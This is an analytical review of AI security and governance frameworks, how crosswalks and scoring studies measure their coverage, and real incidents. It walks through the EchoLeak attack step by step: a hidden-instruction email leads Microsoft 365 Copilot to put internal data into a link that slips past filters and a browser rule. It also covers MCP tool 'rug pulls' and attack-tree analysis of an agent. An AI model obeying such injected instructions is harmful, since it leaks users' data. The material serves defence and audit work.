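Grading helps only if the two items are comparable. West, Hubbard and Friedman, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a US policy organisation, found that the documents they compared differ greatly in focus, scope and audience. They separate operational frameworks, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the AI RMF and Singapore's AI Verify, from broad governance documents, such as the Bletchley Declaration, a statement of governments' shared aims for AI safety. They conclude that these documents complement each other, and recommend further work on emerging gaps.

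West and colleagues used the AI RMF's four functions as the common structure for their comparison. Nearly any management duty fits under Govern, Map, Measure or Manage, which makes the structure convenient but also a poor way to find attacks that the frameworks don't cover.

Dhiman goes further and argues that some differences can't be mapped away at all. He compares the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act in three respects:

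| | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary standard with certification | Binding law, with fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover |
| What it governs | The work of managing risk over a system's life | The organisation's management system | Individual AI systems, and the companies that supply or use them |
| What it means by risk | Something to measure in context | Risk to be assessed and reduced by the organisation, plus effects on people | A category set in advance, mostly by a system's intended purpose |

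Crosswalks usually link the three documents by their controls, which look much alike. For example, all three documents call for risk assessment. Dhiman argues that such a link can fail "silently" because the two rows match even though the duties behind them differ.

Dhiman's clearest case concerns legal force. An ISO certificate shows that a company runs a proper management system, but not that a particular product complies with the AI Act. A company that follows one of the Act's "harmonised standards" will be presumed to comply with the law. Until those standards are in place, he considers it a category error to treat a voluntary certificate as proof of compliance. He is right about the law, but the mistake creates legal liability more than a security hole, because misunderstanding a certificate doesn't make an agent easier to attack.

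A control gap is more likely to come from the difference in what the documents govern. A company could have a suitable, certified policy for checking data quality but never have applied it to the records that the email agent uses. If a crosswalk links that policy to the Act's requirement for data governance in a specific system, the company may mark both as met even though it has no working control for that agent.

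Different meanings of risk can also mislead. Dhiman points out that a system may be high-risk in law although its measured risk is modest, or the other way round. The danger for security is a system that the law doesn't class as high-risk but whose measured risk is high. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring, recruitment and border control, but probably not updating customers' addresses. The agent could still leak the whole customer database. If the company took "not high-risk" under the Act as an answer to the AI RMF's call to measure risk, it might never test the agent.

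These examples make Dhiman's argument convincing in principle. It is harder to say how often such failures happen, because he worked from the documents and earlier commentary and didn't count failed mappings or examine a company misled by one.

As a remedy he proposes a Unified AI Governance Taxonomy. It has five layers for comparing the documents: their purpose, what they govern, how they treat risk, which controls they require, and what evidence they accept. The controls themselves fall into eight domains:

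1. accountability
2. risk and impact assessment
3. data governance
4. transparency and records
5. human oversight
6. robustness, accuracy and security
7. monitoring over the system's life
8. suppliers and general-purpose models

Every control links back to the clauses it came from and forward to its evidence. The company also keeps all three risk verdicts side by side, so that a reassuring internal score can't replace a legal classification. In Dhiman's example of a bank that scores loan applicants, the system stays high-risk in the register whatever the bank's own measurements show.

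Recording separate verdicts would have prevented the mistake with the email agent's risk rating. The taxonomy is less helpful with individual attacks, because it puts all of security in one domain with accuracy and robustness. Its table linking the domains to the three documents doesn't record relations such as "subset" or "intersects", so under NIST's definitions it is only a concept crosswalk. Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the taxonomy in the field. He suggests trying it on a portfolio of real systems and comparing the gaps found with it to those found by teams working separately.

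### A threat that fits several categories and none exactly

Threat catalogues also have a matching problem. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) list 38 threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol in *MCP-38*. They examined the protocol's parts for what an attacker could control, compared the candidate threats with existing frameworks, and kept only those that someone had carried out in a laboratory or in real use. They then linked all 38 to the two OWASP lists, using the 2025 edition of the list for language-model applications.

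In threat MCP-16, the "rug pull", a server changes a tool's description after the company has approved the tool, as in the earlier example of an omission gap. The protocol has no built-in way for the company's software to detect the change.

Shen and colleagues describe this threat's relation to the OWASP lists in three ways. In their review of frameworks, they write that it falls into several categories of the agent list but matches none precisely. In their table, they place it under only supply chain vulnerabilities in the agent list and the similar category in the language-model list. In the text beside the table, they count it among three threats with no OWASP equivalent.

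This is partly an editing slip, but each answer is defensible under a different standard. A rug pull comes through a supplier, so "supply chain" is a reasonable heading. But a company that manages supply chain risk by vetting tools before installation would not catch a change made a month later. It would need to store a fingerprint of the approved description and block the tool if the fingerprint changed. If the company's crosswalk maps MCP-16 to "supply chain" and that row is already ticked for vetting, the company has a mapping gap.

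The table places all 38 threats under at least one category of each OWASP list, including the three that supposedly have no equivalent. Some placements look forced. For instance, the lack of any log of an agent's actions appears under excessive agency and rogue agents. When mappers have only ten broad headings and want to place everything, they can nearly always find one that is close enough. This may also explain why OWASP's own matrix is so full.

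Shen and colleagues' claim that existing frameworks miss these threats also needs some caution. They gave full marks only to their own taxonomy, and they compared it with ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems, rather than ATLAS, its catalogue for AI. Their rug pull example still holds, because it depends only on the difference between vetting a tool once and checking it continually.

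### When a list changes

A link can also be correct when someone makes it and wrong a few months later. According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition of the list kept all ten categories but moved eight of them. The 2025 numbers in the table of Shen and colleagues and the 2026 order in SC Media compare as follows:

| Position | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
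| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
| 3 | Supply chain | Excessive agency |
| 4 | Data and model poisoning | Supply chain |
| 5 | Improper output handling | Data and model poisoning |
| 6 | Excessive agency | Unbounded consumption |
| 7 | System prompt leakage | Misinformation |
| 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Hidden context exposure |
| 9 | Misinformation | Vector and embedding weaknesses |
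| 10 | Unbounded consumption | Improper output handling |

OWASP's codes follow each risk's position in its list, so "LLM06" meant excessive agency in 2025. Suppose the company's risk register has a row labeled only "LLM06", with a note to trim the email agent's permissions. A new employee looks up the sixth risk in the current edition, finds unbounded consumption, and replaces the note with a monthly spending limit. The limit is sensible, but this version gap leaves the company without a row for excessive agency, which has risen to third place.

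Shen and colleagues' table contains 44 links between their threats and the 2025 list. If a reader looked up the codes in the 2026 edition, only the 11 links to the first two categories would still be correct. Writing the year beside each code would prevent this error.

Adding the year would not account for changes in content. The 2026 edition renamed "system prompt leakage" as "hidden context exposure" and widened it to any background text that an attacker can get the model to reveal. In NIST's terms, the new entry is a superset of the old one, and changing only the name in the spreadsheet would hide that difference. A filter that stops the email agent from repeating its operator's instructions would cover the 2025 entry but might still let the agent reveal its tool descriptions.

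Crosswalks that cover many documents have more changes to keep up with. Open Security Architecture's ratings are for Revision 5 of SP 800-53, but they still cite controls such as AC-13, SA-7 and SI-9, which NIST had withdrawn and merged into others. The earlier OWASP crosswalk directs users to a checklist for complying with the EU AI Act by August 2026. Dhiman reports that EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone the duties for most high-risk systems to December 2027. Not every outdated link leaves a gap, since a company that kept to the old date would only be early.

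OWASP runs a weekly automated check for changes in its sources and aims to correct confirmed problems, or publish a warning, within 30 days. These measures protect the master copy, but they don't update a spreadsheet that a company exported last year.

### Whether the control exists

Even a complete and current crosswalk only compares documents. It can help an engineer find a suitable control, but it doesn't show whether her company has installed that control or whether it works.

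OWASP's web tool fills in a little of this. A company can select the frameworks it follows and get a score within a minute, which OWASP labels "self-assessed" and unvalidated. A higher label requires evidence, such as results from automated attacks on a model. The highest, "tool-validated", requires evidence for at least 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities, so a company could earn it with 21 still untested. Compliance reports also count as evidence, although they may show only what a company has written down.

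Shen and colleagues compare links with working defences more directly by checking five security products for the Model Context Protocol against their 38 threats. They list ten threats in all for the five products, although their text puts the total at up to 18. One product looks for rug pulls, but none covers indirect prompt injection, in which hostile instructions arrive in outside data such as a customer's email.

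That attack appears under two categories in each OWASP list, so it looks like one of the better-covered threats. Measures that Shen and colleagues did not examine, such as narrow permissions, might also protect the company. To find out whether they do, someone has to log in with the agent's account and try to export the customer list.

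## Studies that score frameworks against lists of threats

A crosswalk compares frameworks with each other, so it misses any risk that none of them mentions. Several groups of researchers have instead checked each framework against a separate list of threats, failures or security goals. This comes closer to measuring what the frameworks cover on paper, although the results depend heavily on who wrote the list and how much guidance counts as coverage.

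### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

The largest study, *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026), scored 16 frameworks against 193 threats to systems in which several agents share tools, memory and messages. A score of 3 means the framework gives a direct and specific way to reduce the threat, 2 means moderate or indirect guidance, and 1 means minimal guidance. The scale has no zero, so a framework with nothing on a threat also gets a 1. Nguyen and colleagues count a threat as covered if the score is 2 or more.

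One of the 193 threats is that approval screens can hide what agents are about to do. If the example company added a refund agent alongside its email agent, the employee who approves changes of address might approve "Update customer record" without knowing that the refund agent will then issue a payment.

The table gives results for seven of the frameworks. Some of the figures in the last column follow from other counts in the paper.

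| Framework | Score of 2 or 3 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agent guidance | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, a threat list and set of defences by two Amazon Web Services authors | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| NIST's AI RMF, together with its attack taxonomy | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| AI accountability framework of the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) | 40.9% | 0% |
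| AI guidelines of the Defense Innovation Unit, part of the US Defense Department | 6.2% | 0% |

OWASP's entry combines five documents, including the Top 10 for agents and a guide to threat modelling with MAESTRO, so its score, the best in the study, already shows the effect of layering. The score for ATLAS is probably out of date because it is based on a spring 2025 release, and MITRE has since expanded the catalogue's coverage of agents.

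The threshold greatly affects the GAO framework's result, because it scored 2 on 79 threats and never scored 3. Under the framework, an agency should make its AI systems traceable and supervise them, but it doesn't specify any technical controls. A company that followed the framework would know that it needs a record of what its agent does, but would have to design the log itself.

The 16 frameworks score lowest on average for non-determinism (1.231) and data leakage (1.340). Because the lowest possible score is 1, at most 23% of the individual ratings for non-determinism and 34% of those for data leakage were 2 or higher. Non-determinism means that a model can respond differently to the same input. The email agent might ignore a hostile email during a test and follow the instructions in an identical one the next day. Security frameworks may have little on non-determinism because it is more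 a reason to distrust a single successful test than an attack. The low score for data leakage is more worrying for the example company, whose agent handles customer records all day.

Guidance is also thinner for systems already in use. Nguyen and colleagues assign 56 threats to the design phase and 109 to operation. OWASP's guidance scores an average of 2.05 on the design threats and 1.64 on the operational ones.

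### What the 16 frameworks miss together

Five threats scored 1 in every framework:

- exploitation of efficiency measures and resource limits
- data leakage through the planning state of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries out many possible sequences of steps
- non-determinism in Monte Carlo tree search
- non-determinism in hierarchical task network planning, which splits a goal into smaller tasks
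- "other" ways of exploiting trust between agents

The last is a catch-all category, so no framework could be expected to address it by name. Three of the others involve planning methods that the email agent probably doesn't use.

Together, the 16 frameworks offer at least indirect guidance on 188 of the 193 threats (97.4%). The other five (2.6%) are omission gaps. This is strong evidence that a large combination of frameworks leaves few risks unnamed. But few companies adopt 16 frameworks, and a smaller set could miss more.

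The same figures give a rough check on whether frameworks miss the same threats. The eight frameworks with the highest coverage each cover between 40.9% and 65.3% of the list. If their misses were independent, then by the union formula these eight would together miss about 0.2% of the threats, or less than one threat. All 16 frameworks together still miss five, probably because some of their gaps overlap, as in Littlewood and Strigini's work on intrusion detectors. Five threats are too few to measure this overlap well.

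Coverage is much lower at the stricter threshold, a score of 3, which means direct mitigation. The seven frameworks in the table directly mitigate 28, 9, 6, 19, 10, 0 and 0 threats. The paper gives no combined figure, but together they cover between 28 and 72 threats, depending on how much they overlap. At least 121 of the 193 threats therefore have no direct mitigation in any of the seven.

A company can still protect itself against those 121 threats, but it has to work out the controls from general advice. The invented 85% rate used earlier for this step may therefore be too optimistic.

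### A threat list drafted by AI

These percentages depend on the quality of the threat list. To make the list, Nguyen and colleagues compiled a technical description of agent systems in 86 chapters, then had a generative AI model look for threats to each part, which produced about 1,700 candidates. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI checked whether the candidates were technically sound and specific to multi-agent systems, and the team revised or removed those that failed. The abstract refers to "domain experts", but the method section describes only this one reviewer.

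The 193 items are groups of narrower threats. For instance, the item on approval screens contains six. A framework that helps with one or two of them could plausibly get a 2 for the whole item, so the scores may hide gaps within items. Nguyen and colleagues also do not report checking whether a second person would have given the same scores.

The threats are explicitly presented as plausible attacks, not confirmed weaknesses in real products, but each has equal weight in the percentages. For example, a leak through the internal state of a tree search counts as much as an attack that criminals use every week.

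The instructions also made low scores more likely by requiring the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, including those in the AI RMF and NIST's attack taxonomy. This requirement makes sense for a study of multi-agent risks, but it filters out many of the threats that NIST's documents handle best. NIST's 48.7% therefore measures its coverage of a deliberately difficult set of threats, not of AI threats in general.

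The abstract also wrongly states that "no reviewed framework achieves majority coverage of any single category". A framework that covers 65.3% of the whole list must cover more than half of at least one category. The category table confirms this, because OWASP's guidance averages 2.16 on the 19 threats to identity and provenance, which is possible only if at least 11 of them scored 2 or more. The abstract probably garbles one of the paper's captions, which states that no category is meaningfully covered by most of the frameworks.

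### Whether the customer gets the right model

A company that rents its model has further risks, which a list of attacks on agents can easily overlook. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, studied language models sold as cloud services. They compared seven groups of frameworks and laws with six security goals:

1. keeping the model and the application's instructions secret
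2. keeping users' data secret
3. making the model follow its provider's and developer's rules, despite attacks such as prompt injection
4. delivering the model, and charging for the usage, that the customer agreed to
5. keeping the service available and its costs bounded
6. making outputs traceable and behaviour open to audit

A framework covers a goal if it lists concrete threats or requirements for that goal. It partially covers the goal if it addresses it only through general governance or an entry on a related subject.

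OWASP's list for language-model applications and MITRE ATLAS both cover goals 1, 2, 3 and 5. NIST's AI RMF and its generative AI profile cover 2, 3 and 6. A company that uses OWASP's list together with NIST's documents has guidance on five of the six goals, one more than with OWASP's list alone.

The exception is goal 4, which Zhou and colleagues call service integrity. Several frameworks cover part of it in their supply chain entries, which deal with malicious model files. But none of the seven groups requires that customers be able to check which model answered a request or how many tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) it used.

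This omission has practical consequences. Zhou and colleagues cite a mid-2024 audit of nine companies that sold access to Meta's open Llama models. At 11 of 31 access points, the pattern of answers differed from the original model's. A provider might cause this by compressing a model to save money, without intending to deceive. But if the email agent's provider did so, the company would have run its hostile-email tests on a different model from the one now reading its mail.

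Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues examined, only one lets a customer check which model a service is running without the provider's help. It compares the service's answers with answers from a copy of the original model. If the model is closed, the customer can't copy it, and the test can only detect whether the service has changed since an earlier test. The test can't verify the bill in either case.

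Goal 5 has the opposite problem. OWASP, ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance all list attacks that run up costs, but none of the 50 defences addresses them. The actual gap is probably smaller, because ordinary spending caps and rate limits can help, but the sample consists of research papers and researchers may have no reason to publish on them.

Zhou and colleagues name the clauses behind their ratings, so others can check them. However, they used OWASP's 2025 list, although the 2026 edition had come out three months earlier. They also chose goal 4 partly because existing classifications lacked it, so its absence from the frameworks is unsurprising. The audit of Llama services provides the convincing evidence for the gap.

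### Staff who use their own AI tools

Some of the risks on other lists come from how an organisation works. Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan (2026), in *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations*, drew up ten causes of failure in government bodies from earlier literature. They rated the coverage of each in five frameworks: NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001, the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, and COBIT, a framework for managing IT. The best rating that each cause received from any of the five was as follows:

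| Best rating | Causes of failure |
|---|---|
| Full | No procurement policy for AI; exposure through suppliers; data leaving approved countries; AI decisions that nobody can explain |
| Partial | Staff adopting AI faster than rules can change; no unit responsible for staff use of AI; too few security staff; poor knowledge of AI among staff |
| None | Shadow AI, meaning staff use of unapproved AI tools; alert fatigue, meaning more security warnings than staff can examine |

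The five frameworks together give at least partial coverage of eight causes and full coverage of four. The AI RMF fully covers two causes (procurement and unexplained decisions), and ISO/IEC 27001 fully covers the other two (suppliers and data location). A government body that uses these two frameworks would not gain full coverage of any more causes by adding the other three.

Some of the ratings are doubtful. Salahuddin and colleagues write that the frameworks do not address the lack of a responsible unit, but their table rates all five as "partial" on it. They justify a "full" rating for the AI RMF by its "Explain function", which is not one of the framework's four functions. The "none" rating for shadow AI also seems harsh, since ISO/IEC 27001 includes a control on preventing data leaks. A filter that stops employees from pasting customer records into websites also works when the website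 is a chatbot. Salahuddin and colleagues describe the ratings as their own analytical judgements and plan to test the list of causes with interviews and case studies.

Bello and Hastings (2026), in *Governing Bring Your Own AI*, looked at one form of shadow AI, in which employees do company work through their personal accounts with services such as ChatGPT. They split the problem into six risks, including data exposure, breaches of the law and false output. They then estimated how much of the frameworks' guidance on these risks a company could enforce:

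gap = 1 − α × (share of risks covered on paper)

Here α is the fraction of the guidance that remains enforceable when the account belongs to the employee. Bello and Hastings set α at 0.25 and got a gap of about 0.77, which implies that coverage on paper is about (1 − 0.77) / 0.25, or 92%.

Most of the gap therefore comes from the choice of α. If all the guidance were enforceable, the gap would be 0.08. With α at 0.25, the gap would be at least 0.75 even if the frameworks covered every risk perfectly. Bello and Hastings also tried values from 0.15 to 0.40, which gave gaps from 0.86 to 0.63. This range shows how sensitive the gap is to α, but doesn't show which value is right.

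Their estimate of how to close the gap has the same weakness. The gap falls to 0.08 once a company has installed seven families of technical controls, such as filters that stop confidential data from leaving. But an assumption built into the formula is that the seven together remove 90% of the gap. Bello and Hastings describe the model as directional, not empirical, and acknowledge that a single researcher coded the 30 documents behind it.

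The reasoning behind α is still sound, because a company can't apply its login rules to an account it doesn't own or read that account's logs. Bello and Hastings describe a 2026 case in which an employee of a community bank used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, dates of birth and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the event to the US securities regulator, blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. The case is a clear example of a risk that written guidance alone doesn't control, though one case isn't enough to set a value for α.

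### A percentage that doesn't measure coverage

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that the AI RMF leaves 69.23% of identified risks "unaddressed". The study did not measure coverage, so this figure does not mean that the framework covers about 31% of those risks.

Five researchers read three documents line by line: the AI RMF, the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), and an AI and data protection toolkit from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. They found 136 "security concerns", meaning recommendations that could weaken security if followed as written, and rated the probability and severity of each. They agreed well with each other, with reliability scores of 0.84 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Four industry experts then reviewed a subset, weighted towards the most serious concerns, and a concern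 needed support from at least three of them.

The "unaddressed" percentage is the share of these concerns that the researchers rated as high or extremely high risk. The concerns are all criticisms of the document, so the percentage leaves out anything the document handles well. Finding another 78 minor flaws in the AI RMF would have halved the percentage while making the document look worse.

The published percentages also don't match the published counts:

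| Document | Concerns | Rated high or worse | Share from these counts | Share as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF | 78 | 49 | 62.8% | 69.23% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 60.7% | 75.00% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63.3% | 80.00% |

A later passage gives the AI RMF's figure as 56.41%, and one table swaps the AI RMF's counts with ALTAI's. The mismatch between the counts and the percentages may have arisen because the researchers took the counts from a lookup table of probability and severity but calculated the percentages from numerical scores. The counts put all three documents within three percentage points of each other, so the claim that the ICO toolkit has the largest gap has little support.

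The individual criticisms are more useful. Of the 78 criticisms of the AI RMF, 32 concern processes that the document doesn't fully define, and 20 concern ambiguous wording. For instance, the framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them. It also refers to regular tracking without saying how often, so the example company could count checking its agent's permissions once every three years as regular.

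*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* illustrates its concerns with real incidents, but some are poor evidence about the documents. The data breach at the health insurer Anthem, for example, happened in 2015, eight years before NIST published the AI RMF. The researchers also acknowledge that ALTAI and the ICO toolkit were not meant to be sets of security controls. Most importantly for layering, they audited each document separately, so they didn't consider whether a second framework would supply detail missing from the first.

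### How the list shapes the score

The studies that rate several frameworks agree on one pattern. Combinations do well if indirect guidance counts, and noticeably worse if it doesn't:

| Study | At least partial guidance from some framework | Specific or full guidance from some framework |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 97.4% of threats | 14.5% to 37.3%, for the seven frameworks above |
| Salahuddin and colleagues | 8 of 10 causes | 4 of 10 causes |
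| Zhou and colleagues | 6 of 6 goals | 5 of 6 goals |

This suggests that true omission gaps are fairly rare in large combinations, and that lack of detail is the more common weakness. It is also a reason to worry about mapping gaps, because a tick-box crosswalk marks partial guidance as covered. The agreement between the three studies is only moderately strong evidence, because in each one the authors drew up the list and did the rating themselves.

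The scores for any one framework vary much more. OWASP's guidance covers 65.3% of the threats in Nguyen and colleagues' list. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) compares 12 defences with threats to the Model Context Protocol. An entry labelled only "OWASP" scores 17%, and the best of the 12 scores 34%. The two OWASP figures may refer to different documents, and a defence is not quite the same as guidance. Even so, a company that saw only the 17% figure could reach a very different conclusion from one that saw only the 65.3% figure.

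Scores also depend on how finely the list divides threats. In the same table, two of the 12 defences have a mark in all seven threat categories: a set of enterprise frameworks and the principles of zero trust (an approach that trusts no user or device by default). Each covers only 30% of the individual threats but would score 100% in a study that counted categories.

The same effect appears between studies of shadow AI. Salahuddin and colleagues searched five frameworks for provisions on unapproved AI tools and found none. Bello and Hastings divided a similar problem into familiar risks, such as data exposure, and found that their frameworks covered about 92% of it on paper. The two studies used partly different frameworks, but their results probably differ mainly because Salahuddin and colleagues looked for the problem by name, while Bello and Hastings looked for its component risks.

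A list of threats can also start from what a framework lacks. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (2025) uses research on multi-agent systems to propose additions to the guide. It notes, for example, that the guide doesn't model threats that arise only when individually safe agents work together. These are boundary gaps, and the proposed additions could help a company with many agents. But a search for omissions can't show what share of threats the guide already covers.

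These percentages therefore don't measure how well the frameworks cover a particular system. The example company has one agent, so many of the 193 multi-agent threats don't apply to it, while a salesperson with a personal chatbot account might be among its largest risks. The company would probably learn more about its frameworks by checking them against a list of 30 threats drawn from its own tools, data and staff than from any of the published scores.

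## What real incidents reveal about gaps between layers

Scoring studies compare frameworks with lists of possible threats. Attacks on real systems offer a different check, because they show where defences failed in practice. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared 52 case studies from MITRE ATLAS with the OWASP Top 10 for language-model applications. They used directed content analysis, in which researchers start from existing categories and sort the material into them. They found "substantial but uneven alignment", with three kinds of mismatch:

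- Some OWASP categories rarely appear in the ATLAS cases.
- Some weaknesses are specific to one medium, such as images.
- Attackers prepare before they strike, for example by practising on a stand-in model, and OWASP's list doesn't capture this.

None of these is necessarily a control gap for the company with the email agent. A category might be rare in ATLAS because attackers seldom exploit it or because victims don't report it. Image weaknesses matter only if the agent reads pictures that customers attach. The company can't stop an attacker from practising on a model at home, but it can avoid publishing details of its filters.

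All 52 cases come from ATLAS, so a company that uses both catalogues already has a description of every one. The comparison is a good reason to use ATLAS alongside the OWASP list, but it can't be used to find risks that both miss. The paper is also short and comes from a conference track for emerging research, so its results are best treated as preliminary.

Not all of the ATLAS evidence comes from real incidents either. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) introduced three grades for techniques: "feasible" if the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. ATLAS had 33 case studies when the grades were introduced in October 2025 and 57 by August 2026, so the mismatches could change quickly.

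Broader categories leave fewer incidents unclassified. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) sorts 133 documented AI incidents from 2025 into nine domains, with none left over. This is not very surprising, since one domain is as broad as "misuse". Finding out which control failed is harder than classifying an incident, because it requires tracing the incident step by step.

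### EchoLeak: one email and several safeguards

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending an employee a single email. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May. The details became public on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used it.

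Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstructed the attack from public reports and linked each step to framework items. In simplified form:

| Step | What happened to the safeguard | OWASP category | SP 800-53 controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outside email brings in hidden instructions | A filter for prompt injection missed them | Prompt injection | Input validation, spam protection, monitoring |
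| An employee asks a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files | Nothing kept outside text apart from internal data | Excessive agency | Least privilege |
| Copilot puts internal data into a link in its answer | A link filter didn't recognise the format | Insecure output handling | Information flow, boundary protection, monitoring |
| The employee's software opens the link automatically, through a Microsoft Teams service | A browser rule blocked unknown sites but trusted Microsoft's | Insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure | Information flow, boundary protection, monitoring |
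| Copilot's answer doesn't mention the email | The employee got no warning | Overreliance | Audit records and their review |

EchoLeak crossed at least four of MAESTRO's layers: the email (data operations), the model, the software that assembled the answer (agent frameworks) and the browser rule (security and compliance). Every step has an OWASP category and at least one control in SP 800-53, so the attack wasn't an omission gap. But Reddy and Gujral chose these categories and controls after they knew how the attack worked. An engineer who read "boundary protection" before the attack might not have thought to check what a Teams service could fetch.

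Two of the failures were ordinary faults in single components. The injection filter missed a cleverly worded email, and the link filter handled links written one way but not another. Better testing of each filter might have found both problems.

The browser rule and the Teams service are a clearer example of a boundary gap. The rule let Copilot's answers load content from approved Microsoft addresses, and the Teams service fetched content from whatever address it received. Each worked as intended, but together they let data reach any site. Copilot couldn't send email, so a reviewer who looked only at its tools could have concluded that it had no way to send data out. The browser supplied the missing capability, as in Spera's example of two components that are safe separately but not together.

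An ownership gap between companies is unlikely here, because Microsoft ran all of these parts and customers didn't need to do anything to get the fix. Different teams within Microsoft may have made conflicting assumptions, but the public reports don't show whether they did.

EchoLeak also shows a weakness in the usual calculation for layered defences, which multiplies the miss rates of independent safeguards. That gives the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets past them all, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one combination that works. Aim Security's researchers chose their attack deliberately, working on the safeguards in turn and considering another Microsoft service before settling on Teams.

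Reddy and Gujral rated eight possible defences and expected four to stop the final automatic leak: lists of permitted addresses, stricter browser rules, a controlled route for loading images, and human approval of outside content. They expected that tagging outside text as untrusted would not be enough. These ratings are judgements, because they ran no experiments, although a passage about the ratings mentions "our tests". They also write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects, yet in their table they rate a similar restriction as unable to stop the leak.

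The labels for EchoLeak have also changed. Reddy and Gujral used codes from OWASP's 2023 list, although the 2025 edition was already out and had reassigned four of their five codes to other categories. They included the year and category names beside the codes, which should prevent confusion. The official weakness type changed too. INCIBE's entry lists EchoLeak as command injection, while Microsoft's record in the vulnerability database GCVE, updated in February 2026, uses a broader type for output that causes harm in another component. The newer label fits better because the leak depended on what the browser did with Copilot's answer.

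### Salesloft Drift: stolen keys

The Salesloft Drift case was an actual theft. Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, which the sales software firm Salesloft bought in 2024, according to The Record. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep customer records, by giving it an OAuth token. This digital key lets one service use another on a customer's behalf without a password.

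Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center* and an advisory by Google's investigators, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, give the sequence:

1. Between March and June 2025, an intruder used Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, to download code and look for passwords and keys.
2. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment at Amazon and took customers' tokens.
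3. From 8 to 18 August, the intruder used the tokens to export data from many companies' Salesforce systems, and searched that data for more passwords and keys. On 9 August, the intruder also used Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.
4. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce.
5. On 28 August, Google warned customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

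Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, published a detailed account of how an intruder stole data from its Salesforce system. The intruder first logged in on 12 August, spent several days learning how the system worked, and then copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in just over three minutes. Customers had pasted passwords and keys into some of these cases. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, but saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

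The theft passed through GitHub, Amazon, Salesloft and Salesforce before it reached Cloudflare's data. Larsen and colleagues found no flaw in the core Salesforce platform, which accepted valid tokens. The frameworks already list the main risks. OWASP's lists include supply chain risks and the abuse of identities and privileges, and SP 800-53 has controls for passwords and keys, least privilege and monitoring.

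Salesloft's repairs suggest which of its controls were missing or weak. It replaced secrets found in its code, added tools to keep new ones out, stopped using personal access tokens on GitHub, improved its logs and cut privileges. Customers might also have limited the damage by allowing Drift to log in to their Salesforce systems only from the IP addresses it normally used, because the stolen tokens would probably have been useless elsewhere. Salesloft published a list of those addresses and told its partners to treat logins from anywhere else as suspect. Cloudflare now recommends restricting logins by IP address.

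There may also have been an ownership gap. The connection between Drift and Salesforce runs between two outside firms, so a customer could easily have assumed that one of them was watching it. Cloudflare notes that logs of such connections can be hard to capture. It learned of the theft on 23 August, three days after Salesloft had cancelled the tokens. Elastic, a software company, received no notice that the theft had affected it, but checked anyway and found one exposed email account. Salesloft could cancel OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who used another kind of key had to cancel it themselves. The public accounts don't record what each company had assumed, however, and Cloudflare accepted responsibility for its choice of tools.

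Ordinary security failures explain most of this case better than layering does. The published accounts describe no prompt injection or other attack on a model, and a calendar app with the same tokens would have exposed the same data. If the tool servers in the email agent example hold tokens for the company's mail and customer database, an attacker could steal those tokens and reach the data without going through the agent. More guidance about AI models would do little to prevent that.

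### Tracing an attack through OpenClaw

Incident reports explain attack routes after someone has found them, but companies can also look for them in advance. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this and applies it to OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Its hypothetical user is a developer who runs a booking website and gives OpenClaw access to support emails, the customer database and the Telegram messaging app.

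The method starts with a harm, such as the theft of customer records, and works backwards to what an attacker must achieve. Here, a malicious customer has to manipulate the model and also get the data out. Each objective may have several possible routes, which the analyst rates as low, moderate or high in likelihood. An attacker needs only the best route to each objective but has to achieve both objectives, so the overall likelihood is:

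L = min(max(a₁, a₂, …), max(b₁, b₂, …))

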